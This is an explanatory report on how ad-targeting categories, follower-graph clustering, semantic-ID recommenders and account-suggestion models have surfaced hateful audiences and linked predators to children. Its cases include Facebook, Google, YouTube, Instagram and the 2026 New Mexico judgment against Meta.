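A few months later, a punk musician in Los Angeles tried to promote a concert to fans of black metal, and Facebook's tool also suggested "National Socialist black metal". The musician told a reporter, which led to the Los Angeles Times investigation *Facebook decided which users are interested in Nazis* (2019). Facebook had blocked obvious terms such as "Nazi" and "Hitler", but advertisers could still reach more than a million people interested in Joseph Goebbels or Mussolini's National Fascist Party. The category for the concentration camp doctor Josef Mengele grew from 117,150 to 127,010 people while the newspaper was reporting.

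Facebook told the newspaper that it generated these categories automatically from activity such as liking or commenting on adverts or joining certain groups. It also said that advertisers had seldom used the categories and that the few resulting adverts linked to historical content. That explanation is plausible for Goebbels, whom many people know from documentaries. An interest in Skrewdriver, a neo-Nazi band with a song called "White Power", is harder to explain innocently. The band's category had only 2,120 members, so the tool prompted for a larger audience. It suggested a clothing brand associated with neo-Nazism, then "NPD Group", the name of both a market research firm and a German far-right party. Facebook said that the people in the "NPD Group" category were interested in the research firm.

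The newspaper's adverts reached 4,153 people in 24 hours for $25. Facebook agreed that its moderators should have removed the Nazi categories. Human review had now failed twice, even though Facebook had removed 5,000 problematic categories in August 2018, before either case became public.

### Search phrases and data brokers

Google's search advertising tool had a similar problem. In the same week as ProPublica's report, BuzzFeed News' *Google Allowed Advertisers To Target People Searching Racist Phrases* reported that when a reporter entered an antisemitic question as a keyword, the tool suggested 77 more phrases, including "jewish control of banks". The tool based its suggestions on search trends and the text of the web page the advert linked to. BuzzFeed News had chosen a page that contained relevant language, which may explain some of the suggestions. Its adverts appeared 17 times before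 Google disabled all but one of the keywords.

Facebook's categories targeted groups of people, while Google's keywords targeted searches as people made them. BuzzFeed News pointed out that Google's system was harder to police because advertisers could enter any phrase they expected someone to search for. Google therefore had no complete list to review in advance, though its software could check each phrase when an advertiser entered it. When BuzzFeed News tried the categories that Slate had found on Facebook, Google's software rejected three of them.

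Data brokers, which compile and sell information about people, often name their categories deliberately. In 2023 Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher, shared with journalists a file from Xandr, an advertising platform owned by Microsoft. The Markup's *From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) describes the file's 650,000 rows from 93 suppliers, each naming a segment that advertisers could pay to use. Some segments named illnesses and medicines. Others covered visitors to mosques, people who feel they "get a raw deal out of life", and people whom a supplier rated as neurotic and "Easily Deflated".

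Many of these category names read like marketing copy. One, for adults with ADHD, included the instruction "NO COLORADO", and The Markup connects such notes with state privacy laws. Somebody had evidently considered what the label meant and decided the category could be sold in other states. More careful reading wouldn't have changed that decision, so preventing such sales requires a rule about what brokers may sell.

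The file dates from May 2021. It had fewer than 650,000 groups of people, because some of its rows exist to keep adverts away from certain topics. It doesn't show how accurate the segments were. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, found that a supermarket's records placed him in "Tough Times", an Experian segment for older people on low incomes. He said the income figures were far too low and suspected the shop's location was the reason. Microsoft took the file down after The Markup asked about it. Xandr had published it "inadvertently", the company told the German news site netzpolitik.org, which reported the remark in *EU country comparison*.

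### What advertisers can choose in 2026

Facebook has repeatedly cut the list of categories that advertisers can target. In late 2021 it announced that it would stop letting them use interest categories about race, religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. More than three months after the change was due to take effect, the reporters Waller and Lecher found that "Hinduism" and "young conservatives" were gone, but that obvious stand-ins for race, religion, health and sexual orientation were still available. For example, an advertiser may still be able to target Hindus by selecting people interested in a Hindu festival. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan et al., 2024) lists inferred religion, ethnicity and political leaning among the attributes that platforms have removed to prevent abuse.

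In January 2025 Meta stopped letting advertisers exclude people by detailed interests. That October it began merging interests into broader groups, and campaigns that still used the old options were to stop running by 15 January 2026, according to Meta's *Version 24.0* (2025). MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* reports that Meta had explained earlier cuts of this kind by saying the options were rarely used, too narrow or related to sensitive topics.

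The fields behind the 2017 scandal are still available for ad targeting. Meta's *Advanced targeting*, a page for developers updated in June 2026, lists schools, majors, employers and "self-declared" work, with up to 200 entries each. Advertisers must choose the entries from Meta's list, so keeping out harmful ones depends on how well Meta screens it.

Increasingly, though, advertisers don't pick categories at all. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* describes a setting that treats the advertiser's audience as a suggestion. It is on by default if the advertiser leaves age, gender and interests alone, and advertisers who set firm limits on these must explicitly turn it on or off. The setting still enforces the advertiser's choices of location, language, people to exclude and minimum age, but the minimum age can't be higher than 25. With the setting on, a company that sells retirement cruises can suggest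 people over 55 but can't limit its ads to them.

Google has also moved toward automated targeting. Advertisers can still choose segments based on habits, life events and recent shopping, or build custom ones from their own keywords. But Google's *About optimized targeting* explains that the software treats these segments as a starting point and may stop using them if it finds people who respond better. In Google's example, a rafting company chooses the segment "traveling families", and the system drops it because those families don't book. Advertisers can turn this feature off in some types of campaign, but not in Performance Max, the most automated type, according to Google's *Use optimized targeting*.

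Automated audiences remove part of the problem. An advertiser who wants to reach antisemites has fewer labels to choose from, and the platform no longer shows hateful phrases to advertisers who weren't looking for them. But antisemites still use the platform, and their behaviour still distinguishes them. Suppose a dealer in Nazi memorabilia advertises an antique dagger without naming an audience. If the advert passes review, the system uses the first people who click on it to decide who sees it next. The dealer could end up reaching some military historians and much the same audience that the category "Jew hater" once offered.

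This example is an inference from how Meta and Google describe their products, and outsiders would find it hard to test. ProPublica, Slate and the Los Angeles Times found their categories by typing words into a search box, but an audience that software assembles from clicks may have no name to search for. Google's *About audience signals for Performance Max campaigns* confirms that adverts may go to people outside the audience an advertiser suggests. Google shows advertisers which of its named segments responded well, but only after the adverts have run, and a dealer who is pleased with the buyers has no reason to report those segments.

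## How unsupervised clustering forms groups that nobody named

Facebook's "Jew hater" category had a name because users had typed one. When software groups people by their behaviour, the group may have only a number. One such system is X's SimClusters, which builds its groups from the follow graph, the record of who follows whom. *SimClusters* (Satuluri, Wu and colleagues, 2020) described the system when the company was still Twitter, and X's help page *Communities Recommendations* explains the steps.

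### From follows to communities

SimClusters compares accounts by their followers. It uses a measure called cosine similarity, which for follows works out as:

similarity = shared followers / √(followers of one account × followers of the other)

Suppose a baker and a cake maker have four followers each and share three of them. Their similarity is 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75. Scores range from 0 for accounts with no followers in common to 1 for accounts with exactly the same followers. Dividing by the square root stops famous accounts from looking similar to everyone. If the cake maker had 400 followers and still shared three with the baker, their similarity would be 3 / √(4 × 400) = 0.075.

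Now add a cycling coach and a bike mechanic:

| Account | Followers |
|---|---|
| Baker | Ana, Ben, Cem, Dee |
| Cake maker | Ben, Cem, Dee, Eve |
| Cycling coach | Eve, Fay, Gus, Hal |
| Bike mechanic | Fay, Gus, Hal, Ivy |

The coach and the mechanic also have a similarity of 3/4. The cake maker and the coach share only Eve, so their similarity is 1/4, and the other pairs share no followers. The software turns these numbers into a graph in which each account is a point and each similarity is the weight of the line between two points. It then deletes every line whose weight is below a threshold, a step X calls noise removal. A threshold of 0.3 would delete the line between the cake maker and the coach, leaving two separate pairs.

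A community detection algorithm then groups accounts that have strong links to one another. X's version uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which tries random changes, keeps those that improve the grouping, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to escape a poor early grouping. Engineers set the number of communities, k. With k = 2, the baker and the cake maker form community 1, and the coach and the mechanic form community 2.

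X stores the result in a "Known For" matrix, a table with a row for each account and a column for each community. Each account can belong to at most one community. Multiplying the table of follows by the "Known For" matrix gives the "Interested In" matrix, which has a row for each follower. If every membership counts as 1, a person's row shows how many accounts they follow in each community: (2, 0) for Ben, (1, 1) for Eve and (0, 2) for Fay.

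A new post starts with an empty row. Each time someone likes it, the software adds that person's row to the post's. If Ben and Eve like a post, its row becomes (3, 1). Its cosine similarity is about 0.95 with Ana's row, which is (1, 0), and 0.32 with Fay's, so a recommender that matches posts to users this way would offer it to Ana first. The calculation does not use the post's text, so the result would be the same whether the post was about sourdough or a divorce.

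According to X, the Known For matrix covers the 20 million most-followed accounts and about 145,000 communities, an average of 138 accounts each. The company also uses SimClusters to recommend videos, pick posts for notifications and suggest user-run groups called Communities. These groups have names and moderators, unlike the communities the algorithm detects.

The help page is undated, but the file that assigns accounts to communities has "20M145K2020" in its name, so the figures probably date from 2020. X still used SimClusters in August 2026, though the number of communities may have changed. The code that X published on 13 August included SimClusters, and Antipov reports that it works alongside X's newer Phoenix software to find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. In May, X had listed only Phoenix as a source of such posts, which suggested that it might have dropped SimClusters.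 The May code was all Rust and Python, with none of the Scala in which SimClusters is largely written. *Auf GitHub*, Pensler's article for the German technology site ComputerBase, puts Scala's share of the August release at about 24%.

### Why harm doesn't show in the numbers

If the baker and the cake maker were instead two accounts that swap tips on hiding an eating disorder, with the same followers, every similarity, matrix and recommendation in the example would stay the same. The algorithm has data showing that the same people follow both accounts, but none on why they do or what the accounts post.

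As with Facebook's interest categories, people in one group can have opposite motives. A recommender could therefore send the same suggestions to a fan of neo-Nazi bands and a researcher who monitors those bands.

Meta has used a similar method on items instead of accounts. *Retrieval Augmentation via User Interest Clustering* (Lyu, Zeng et al., 2024) links two items if at least one person has engaged with both. The Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more internal links than chance would produce, then sorts the items into clusters. The paper calls each cluster an "interest", although nobody asks users what interests them. Meta has deployed a modified version in several products, where it helps recommend short videos.

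Clustering helps a recommender serve people who use it less. Lyu and colleagues found that a basic recommender worked best for its most active users, because it had the most data on them. Clusters let the software fill the gaps in a light user's history with the habits of heavy users who like similar things. It can then suggest items popular in the cluster that the light user has never tried, which the paper presents as a way to uncover latent interests. This works well for someone who has watched three videos about dogs. But if someone has watched three videos about fasting, the heavy users in that cluster may include people with anorexia, and the software would fill the gaps with what those people watch.

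### Three ways a cluster can be harmful

Some clusters accurately capture a harmful interest. If people who trade abusive images follow the same accounts, a good algorithm will group those accounts and recommend each of them to followers of the others. Better data increases the harm, because it helps the software find accounts it had missed. Apart from a few investigators, no legitimate audience would lose out if the platform stopped recommending accounts from the cluster.

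Other clusters contain vulnerable people, such as those who are recently bereaved, in debt or trying to stop gambling. Their shared interest may be harmless, and the grouping may even help them if it leads them to a support group. It harms them when a recommender uses it to show them more of what they are trying to avoid, or when an advertiser uses it to sell them a loan. Whether to keep such a cluster therefore depends on how it is used. Deleting it would protect its members from lenders but might also keep them from finding one another.

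A cluster can also stand in for race, religion or health. Suppose 2% of a platform's users are Sikh, but 60% of the people interested in one community are, because its accounts include several temples and a Punjabi radio station. The lift, which is the rate in one group divided by the rate in a comparison group, is 60 / 2 = 30. The software never used a field for religion, so removing that field would change nothing. Recommending temple music to this group is harmless and probably welcome, but using the group to decide who sees an advert for a flat can exclude people by religion, even though nobody chose to.

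One cluster can fail in more than one of these ways. For instance, a cluster of accounts about living with HIV may group vulnerable people together and also reveal a diagnosis.

### How the settings change the groups

Engineers choose the number of communities and the similarity threshold, and both affect all three failures. To see the effect of the number, suppose that 100 of the 20 million accounts promote self-starvation, that the algorithm puts them all in the same community, and that communities are equal in size:

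| Number of communities | Accounts in each | Share promoting self-starvation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 145,000 | 138 | 72% |

With 1,000 communities, the 100 accounts fall into a large group about dieting or fitness. People interested in that group will mostly get harmless recommendations, but many who only want to lose a few pounds will occasionally see a dangerous one. With 145,000 communities, fewer people are recommended the harmful accounts, but those who are get little else. A moderator could recognise the smaller community at a glance, but only if they knew which of the 145,000 lists to open. At five minutes a list, one person would need about 12,000 hours to read them all.

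The number of clusters also matters for vulnerable people. A coarse grouping might put recovering gamblers together with betting tipsters. A finer one could separate them, which would improve the gamblers' recommendations but also create a group that a casino would pay to reach.

Using fewer communities tends to weaken a stand-in for religion or race, because merging two groups averages their shares. If a community that is 60% Sikh merges with one of equal size that is 2% Sikh, the result is 31% Sikh, which is still more than 15 times the rate among all users. Using more communities can make the problem harder to spot. The algorithm may divide a religious minority among 50 small groups by city and language, so an auditor looking for a single religious community wouldn't find one.

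The threshold determines which links the algorithm can use. In the example, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 would keep the link between the cake maker and the coach, so one person who likes both cakes and bicycles would connect the two subjects. On a large platform, a low threshold lets a few people connect accounts that should stay apart. If a charity for people with eating disorders and an account that encourages eating disorders have 100 followers each and 30 in common, their similarity is 0.3. Raising the threshold from slightly below 0.3 to slightly above it would delete the link between them.

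Raising the similarity threshold removes weak links, but small, closed groups easily survive it. At a threshold of 0.8, two accounts with 40 followers each must share 32 of them, while two newspapers with a million readers each must share 800,000. People who share a secretive interest may well follow the same few accounts, so a higher threshold could leave their cluster intact while breaking up looser, more innocent ones. It could also preserve the cluster of a congregation whose members all follow the same preachers.

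Deleted links still affect how X describes an account. The Known For matrix allows each account only one community, so X later calculates a fuller description by comparing the account's followers with everyone interested in each community. In the example, the cake maker scores 0.94 for baking but also 0.13 for cycling, because Eve's follow is still in the data. Engineers can use the two settings to make harmful groups larger, smaller or more mixed, but neither setting depends on what the groups are about.

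### The family videos on YouTube

In 2019 Jonas Kaiser, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Yasodora Córdova found that YouTube's recommendation system had grouped home videos of children together and was recommending them to viewers of sexual content. They came across the videos by accident while mapping Brazilian YouTube.

*The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* (Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, 2019) describes a network of 12,341 YouTube channels. The researchers started with 451 channels: political ones, conspiracy channels and the 250 most popular. They added the channels that the owners of those 451 recommended, which gave them 1,851 starting points. They then collected the channels that YouTube listed as related, then the channels related to those, and so on for five rounds. Community detection software divided the resulting network into groups, one of which consisted of sexually suggestive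 channels, some featuring underage girls.

The researchers took the most-viewed videos from these channels, collected YouTube's top 20 recommendations for each and ran community detection again. One of the resulting groups consisted mostly of channels with videos of small children, for example swimming in a pool. Some channels seemed to belong to a parent or the child, while others had apparently collected videos of many children.

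The team shared its data with The New York Times, whose article the NZ Herald republished. The article describes a further test in which a server opened videos and followed the top recommendations thousands of times. Starting from sexually themed videos, the recommendations often moved to younger and younger women, then switched to a near-endless stream of partially clothed children. A mother near Rio de Janeiro said her ten-year-old daughter and a friend had uploaded a video of themselves in a backyard pool, and that it had reached 400,000 views. Some videos linked to the children's social media accounts, which gave viewers a way to contact them.

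The pool video was harmless in itself, but the software placed it next to sexual content and showed it to people who had come for such content. In *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (June 2019), YouTube agreed that the vast majority of videos featuring minors, including those in the news reports, were innocent and broke no rules. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch partly disagreed, saying that some of the few videos they had watched certainly violated YouTube's terms of service.

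There is good evidence that YouTube's software linked these videos, since the researchers collected the links directly from its channel and video recommendations. There is less evidence about why. The article says the software learned partly from users who sought out suggestive images of children, which would explain how a home video got hundreds of thousands of views. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch noticed that most of the videos they checked had only three or four views, while one of a child in very little clothing had more than 250,000. But they checked only a few, view counts don't identify viewers, and YouTube doesn't reveal how its recommender works. The recommender may not have used explicit clusters. The researchers' own software drew the boundaries of the groups, using YouTube's recommendations as data.

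It is also unclear how many people followed these paths. More than half of the channels in the network could eventually lead to the suggestive ones, but most were over ten clicks away. If viewers had a 50% chance of choosing the right link each time, only about one in 1,000 would stay on the path for ten clicks. Viewers who began with erotic videos were much closer. YouTube denied that its recommendations led people towards more extreme material.

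YouTube's recommendations changed as soon as the newspaper contacted the company, and some of the videos no longer led to one another. The company said routine adjustments were probably the cause. While the newspaper was waiting for comment, YouTube also removed the "related channels" feature, saying people seldom used it. After that, nobody could repeat the study. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch had chosen not to publish it as an academic paper, because review might have taken a year and a detailed method could have helped people find the videos. They described the method only after YouTube had removed the feature.

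The researchers wanted YouTube to stop recommending videos of children altogether. MIT Technology Review's *YouTube's algorithm makes it easy for pedophiles to find more videos* (2019) reports that YouTube refused, telling The New York Times that creators relied on the traffic. Instead, it limited recommendations of videos that showed minors "in risky situations", and said it had applied the change to tens of millions of videos. It had also disabled comments on tens of millions of videos and updated the classifier that identifies videos that may put minors at risk. Unlike the recommender, such a classifier assesses what a video shows, but it can protect only the children whose videos it recognises as risky, and it may not distinguish the pool video from any other family video.

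### Item codes in newer recommenders

Some newer recommenders describe each item with a short series of codes, called a semantic ID, and items with similar content tend to share codes. Engineers usually start from an embedding of the item's content. *TriGen* (2026), for example, turns each item's title and description into 2,560 numbers, then compresses them to 32. Residual quantisation converts these 32 numbers into codes.

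*REGER* (2026) sets out the steps. At each level the software has a codebook, a list of possible values with a code for each. It picks the value closest to the embedding, subtracts it, and passes the remainder, or residual, to the next level:

code at level l = the k that minimises ‖r(l−1) − c(l, k)‖²

r(l) = r(l−1) − c(l, chosen code)

Here r(0) is the embedding and c(l, k) is the k-th value in codebook l. For example, an embedding might be the single number 7.3, and the three codebooks might be {0, 5, 10}, {−2, 0, 2} and {−0.5, 0, 0.5}. The closest value in the first codebook is 5, which leaves 2.3. The closest in the second is 2, which leaves 0.3, and the closest in the third is 0.5. These are the second, third and third entries in their codebooks, so the item's semantic ID is (2, 3, 3).

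The first code gives the broad group and later codes refine it. *When Do Pretrained Audio Representations Help Music Recommendation?* (2026) calls the size of each codebook its width and the number of codebooks the depth. Together they control how finely items are grouped, as k does in SimClusters. *TriGen* uses three codebooks of 256 codes, which allow 16.8 million combinations, and its 3,686 items have 3,670 different IDs. A full ID therefore usually identifies one item, and the groups are made up of items that share the first code or two. If ten million videos were spread evenly over the codes, about 39,000 would share a first code and about 150 would share the first two, which is close to the average size of a SimClusters community.

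The recommender then learns to predict codes. TIGER, an early system of this type, trains a neural network on users' histories to generate the ID of the next item, one code at a time. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, deployed OneRec in its main app in 2025. According to *R3-VAE* (2026), OneRec assigns codes by residual k-means, which groups items around average values at each level, and balances the groups so that they are similar in size. As a result, a small harmful theme may end up in a group with unrelated videos, and a big one may be split across several groups. *SIDScope* (2026), a resource for diagnosing problems with semantic IDs, cites a paper on Snapchat's use cases and design choices for them.

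*Item Representations Matter* (2026) explains that items that share a code reuse the same parameters, so engagement with one affects how the model treats the others. This helps the model recommend a new song to likely listeners before anyone has played it. It could also speed up what happened on YouTube. A new post in SimClusters has an empty row until someone likes it, but a home video with a semantic ID could be recommended to the unwanted audience of similar videos as soon as a family uploads it.

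In some ways these groups are easier to inspect than SimClusters communities. If the codes come from content, the items in a group should have something visible in common, and a reviewer can start with 256 broad groups and look further into the worrying ones. Raw embeddings don't come with a list of groups to review. SimClusters does list its communities, and X also stores which known topics go with which communities, but an account's place in a community depends on who follows it, so its posts may not explain why it is there.

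The codes can mislead a reviewer, though. In the one-number example, an item at 7.6 is almost identical to the one at 7.3, but it is closer to 10 than to 5, so its ID is (3, 1, 1), which doesn't match (2, 3, 3) at any level. A reviewer who found a harmful video at 7.3 and searched for others with the same first code would miss the one at 7.6. *HASTE* (2026) points out that a wrong code at an early level changes what every later level has to describe, so early errors matter more. Later codes also have no fixed meaning, because they refine whatever came before. *R3-VAE* adds that common ways of making the codes are unstable and depend on how training starts, so a list that a reviewer has checked may no longer apply after the next round of training.

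A recommender can also learn a harmful connection that doesn't appear in the codes. The software could put children's swimming videos in one group and erotic videos in another, as a careful person would. But if enough viewers go from the erotic videos to the swimming ones, the neural network will learn to generate the swimming group's codes after the erotic group's. A reviewer checking the groups would find both sensible and miss that the recommender leads viewers from one to the other.

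## How interest matching connects people who should not be connected

YouTube's recommender led viewers of erotic videos to home videos of children. When a service suggests accounts instead of videos, the same kind of matching can put an adult directly in touch with a child. In 2019 Meta found that Instagram suggested children's accounts to suspected predators far more often than to other adults. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge concluded that these automatic suggestions do the most harm when it comes to grooming and similar crimes on Meta's platforms.

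### How software predicts a follow

Engineers usually treat account suggestion as link prediction. Each follow is a link between two accounts, and they train a model to estimate which missing links will appear next. For each pair of accounts, the model uses features such as how many connections the two share, whether they list the same town, and how closely the candidate resembles accounts the user already follows. Engineers can measure that resemblance with embeddings or clusters. The training data are past suggestions and whether the user followed each suggested account.

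A simple version multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a probability:

z = constant + Σ weight × feature

P(follow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the constant is −5, each shared connection adds 0.3, and resemblance to accounts the user already follows, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a weight of 4. A man who follows forty young gymnasts opens the app, and the software has two candidates for him:

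| Candidate | Shared connections | Resemblance | z | Chance of a follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 4 | 0.2 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| A 13-year-old gymnast | 1 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 25% |

The software suggests the girl first. If the man follows her, that follow becomes a training example and adds another gymnast to the list that new candidates are compared with, making similar suggestions more likely. The features are the same whether he coaches gymnastics, has a niece on the team, or is a predator.

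Instagram's real models are much larger but have a similar aim. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness in the New Mexico case, testified that Meta's algorithms predict from moment to moment what each user is most likely to engage with (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the court that the app had become more sophisticated at using ranking to understand people's interests.

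### What the score leaves out

In the example, the only thing the software estimates about the girl is how likely the man is to follow her. A fuller calculation would be:

value of a suggestion = P(follow) × (benefit to the follower + effect on the person followed)

For most pairs of adults the missing term hardly matters, since the colleague is probably pleased, or at worst indifferent, to gain a follower. For the gymnast it depends on who the man is. Suppose a follow from a harmless adult is worth 1.5 points to the two of them together, a follow from a predator costs 100 points, and q is the chance that a man with this history is a predator. The average value of a follow is then:

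1.5 × (1 − q) − 100 × q

This is negative once q exceeds about 1.5%. At 5% it is about −3.6, so the software shouldn't suggest the girl to such men even if 19 out of 20 of them are harmless. The points are invented, but the threshold will be low whenever the possible harm is much greater than the usual benefit.

On services where both people must agree to connect, the software can also predict whether the other person will accept. When that person is a child, the prediction accounts only for how likely the child is to accept, and a lonely 13-year-old may be quite likely to accept a friendly stranger. A predator can also do harm without following anyone, because a suggestion shows him a profile that he can study or write to.

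### Instagram's 2019 figures

The best evidence of what account suggestions did in practice is an internal Meta report from June 2019. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection regulator, presented it in May 2025 at its antitrust trial against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) reports that minors made up 27% of the follow suggestions Instagram showed to "groomers", the company's word for accounts it had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children. Minors made up 7% of the suggestions it showed to all adults, so the lift is 27 / 7, or about 3.9. The article also reports that Instagram suggested 2 million minors' accounts to the groomers over three months.

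The New Mexico judgment quotes an internal document with a slightly different figure: 26% of the people suggested to groomers were teens. That document is also from June 2019 and also about inappropriate interactions with children on Instagram, so the two may be the same document, with one figure for teens and another for all minors. At 26%, the lift would be about 3.7.

The judgment also describes internal tests from that month that help explain the gap. In those tests, Instagram suggested similar accounts to users who followed minors' accounts, and showed them photos of teenagers in Explore, its page of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. As in the gymnast example, the software offered users more of whatever they had already chosen, so it could help predators without anyone at Instagram deciding to do so.

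Neither Bloomberg Law nor the judge says how Meta identified the groomers, and the criteria affect how the lift should be interpreted. If Meta flagged accounts partly because they followed many minors, that definition would explain some of the lift, since following minors leads to suggestions of minors. A fairer comparison would be with other adults who followed just as many minors, such as coaches and youth workers. If minors also made up 27% of the suggestions those adults saw, the software would have been responding to a pattern of follows and not to anything specific to predators, though the children would have been just as exposed.

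It is also unclear whether Meta flagged these accounts before or after Instagram made the suggestions. If Meta had already flagged them, it was introducing children to people it suspected. If it flagged them afterwards and then looked back at what they had seen, the figures show how much exposure can occur before anyone notices a predator.

In either case, the percentages measure suggestions. They don't show how many of the flagged adults followed a child, sent a message or committed a crime, or how many would have found the same children by searching. They may also miss some children, because if Meta relied on the ages users gave, a 12-year-old who claimed to be 19 would have counted as an adult.

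The 7% matters too. If one adult in 1,000 is a flagged groomer and every adult sees 100 suggestions, those 1,000 adults see about 7,000 suggestions of minors, and the groomer sees 27 of them. Blocking those 27 would be worthwhile, but predators among the 999 adults Meta hadn't flagged would still get suggestions of minors.

In an internal chat from October 2020, which the judgment also quotes, a Meta employee wrote that the People You May Know feature "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections". If that is right, the feature's suggestions led to actual connections between adults and children. But the figure comes from a chat remark, without the underlying count, and some of those adults might have found other children if the feature hadn't existed.

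The 2019 report also analysed 3.7 million user reports of inappropriate comments. About a third came from minors, and 54% of those minors were reporting an adult. So unwelcome contact between adults and children was common on Instagram, though it isn't clear from these figures how the adults found the children.

Meta dismissed the FTC's evidence as "out-of-context and years-old documents". The figures are old and can't show what Instagram suggests today. The FTC used them to argue that Meta had withheld the safety staff Instagram needed after buying it. According to a planning document for early 2019, the team had limited resources and wouldn't do "major proactive work" in several areas, including forms of child exploitation. Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, denied in court that the company had withheld resources from the team, and said that the whole industry struggled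 to protect young people.

### When both sides want to connect

*Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM*, the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of a June 2023 report, describes large networks of Instagram and Twitter accounts that openly advertised sexual images for sale. The sellers presented themselves as minors offering pictures of themselves. Buyers and sellers in this trade were looking for each other, whereas a groomer usually approaches a child who wasn't looking for one. Instagram was the main platform for these networks, and the researchers found that its features helped buyers and sellers connect.

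A few months later, the group ran a smaller follow-up to see whether the platforms had improved. Stanford Internet Observatory's *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem* describes how the researchers mapped the network through follows between accounts, expanding the map each time they identified another seller. They found 162 likely sellers and 70 likely buyers on Instagram, and 81 sellers on Twitter, and referred the accounts to the two companies.

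These numbers are lower than in the first study, but that doesn't mean the trade had shrunk. The researchers collected most of the data in a week, whereas the first study took months, and they had lost the research access to Twitter that they had used before. They also couldn't tell how many of the accounts belonged to the original network. Some sellers may have been adults. One claimed on Instagram to be 14, but an adult website had verified that the seller was at least 18.

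The follow-up measured follows, not suggestions, so it doesn't show how many buyers found a seller through Instagram's suggestions. But link prediction uses the same follows that the researchers used. If the members of a network follow one another, software that looks for shared connections can find new members much as the researchers did, without any information about what the network trades in. On Twitter, where sellers seldom followed other users, the researchers had trouble identifying buyers, and a recommender would also have had fewer connections to use.

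If the score also included the other person's willingness to connect, the result would be worse in this case. A buyer is likely to follow a seller and the seller is likely to accept, so the match would score highly on both counts, and the score would still leave out the effect on the child.

The group's proposals therefore focused on how people find these accounts. It asked the platforms to change their recommendation systems, share warning signs with one another and employ human investigators who could keep up as the network adapted. It argued against restricting encrypted messages because most of the advertising was public.

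### The New Mexico judgment

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. That trial was about what Meta had told young users. After a second trial, without a jury, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August 2026 that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning that they unreasonably interfered with a right belonging to the general public.

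Two of the findings directly concern account suggestions. Finding 31 is that Meta's platforms recommend vulnerable children's accounts to adult sexual predators, and predators' accounts to children, if the algorithms predict that this will lead to engagement. Biedscheid relied partly on Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at the company until 2015 and later a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. Béjar testified that the product is very good at matching people with their interests, so for a user drawn to young children, "it will be really good at connecting you with little girls". Finding 32 is based on the internal evidence from 2019 and 2020: the tests, the 26% figure and the employee's remark about People You May Know.

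Béjar is a critic of Meta, and his testimony alone would be weak evidence, but it is much stronger because Meta's own tests found the behaviour he described. The findings are less well supported on how much abuse the suggestions cause. An expert witness estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023, but that figure isn't limited to Meta's platforms or to people who met through a suggestion. The judge also accepted that Snapchat is the main platform for sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate images of the victim.

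Judge Biedscheid left WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, out of the order, even though a child psychiatrist had testified that it helps predators reach children. WhatsApp doesn't recommend people or content, and the judge found that the risks of contact come mainly from recommendations on Facebook and Instagram.

Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years because he reasoned that a longer one would pay for harms that don't exist yet. He also reduced the sum because other companies share the blame. The total Meta owes, including the jury's penalties, is $942 million, according to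 the New Mexico Department of Justice.

The order also restricts who can meet whom. For five years, Meta must:

- never suggest the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to them, whether the account is public or private
- keep under-18s' Instagram accounts private by default, and leave private accounts out of searches unless someone enters the exact username
- stop adults from messaging under-18s they aren't connected to
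- require a parent's consent before a teenager can loosen the default settings
- disable every account of an adult who sexually exploits a child, and prevent that person from opening new ones

Adults can still search for a teenager by name, so an aunt can find her nephew. Judging by the 2019 figures, the ban on suggestions makes little difference to other adults, because only about one in 14 of the accounts Instagram suggested to them belonged to minors.

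The ban has gaps, though. It covers suggesting children to adults, but the order doesn't expressly prohibit suggesting predators to children, which finding 31 also concerns. A child who follows a suggested adult might then count as connected to that adult, and the ban on messages would no longer apply. The ban also mentions accounts but not posts, so Instagram might still be able to show an adult photos from a teenager's public account, as it did in the 2019 tests. The order applies only to accounts in New Mexico.

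### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

New Mexico had also asked for changes to the algorithms themselves. Biedscheid refused them all, although, according to the findings, those algorithms caused much of the harm.

Judge Biedscheid called the state's requests "vague and aspirational" and wanted requirements that a court could measure. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. Biedscheid held that it didn't block the lawsuit, because the state was challenging the design of the platforms and not anybody's posts. But an order to redesign the algorithms would change how users' posts appear, and would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, describes the decision as an attempt to strike a difficult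 balance.

Meta had compared itself to a factory, arguing that a court may order a polluter to stop its emissions but not to close down. Biedscheid used the same comparison against the company, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and adverts as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. Rewriting the algorithms would be like putting the factory into receivership, with someone other than its owner in charge.

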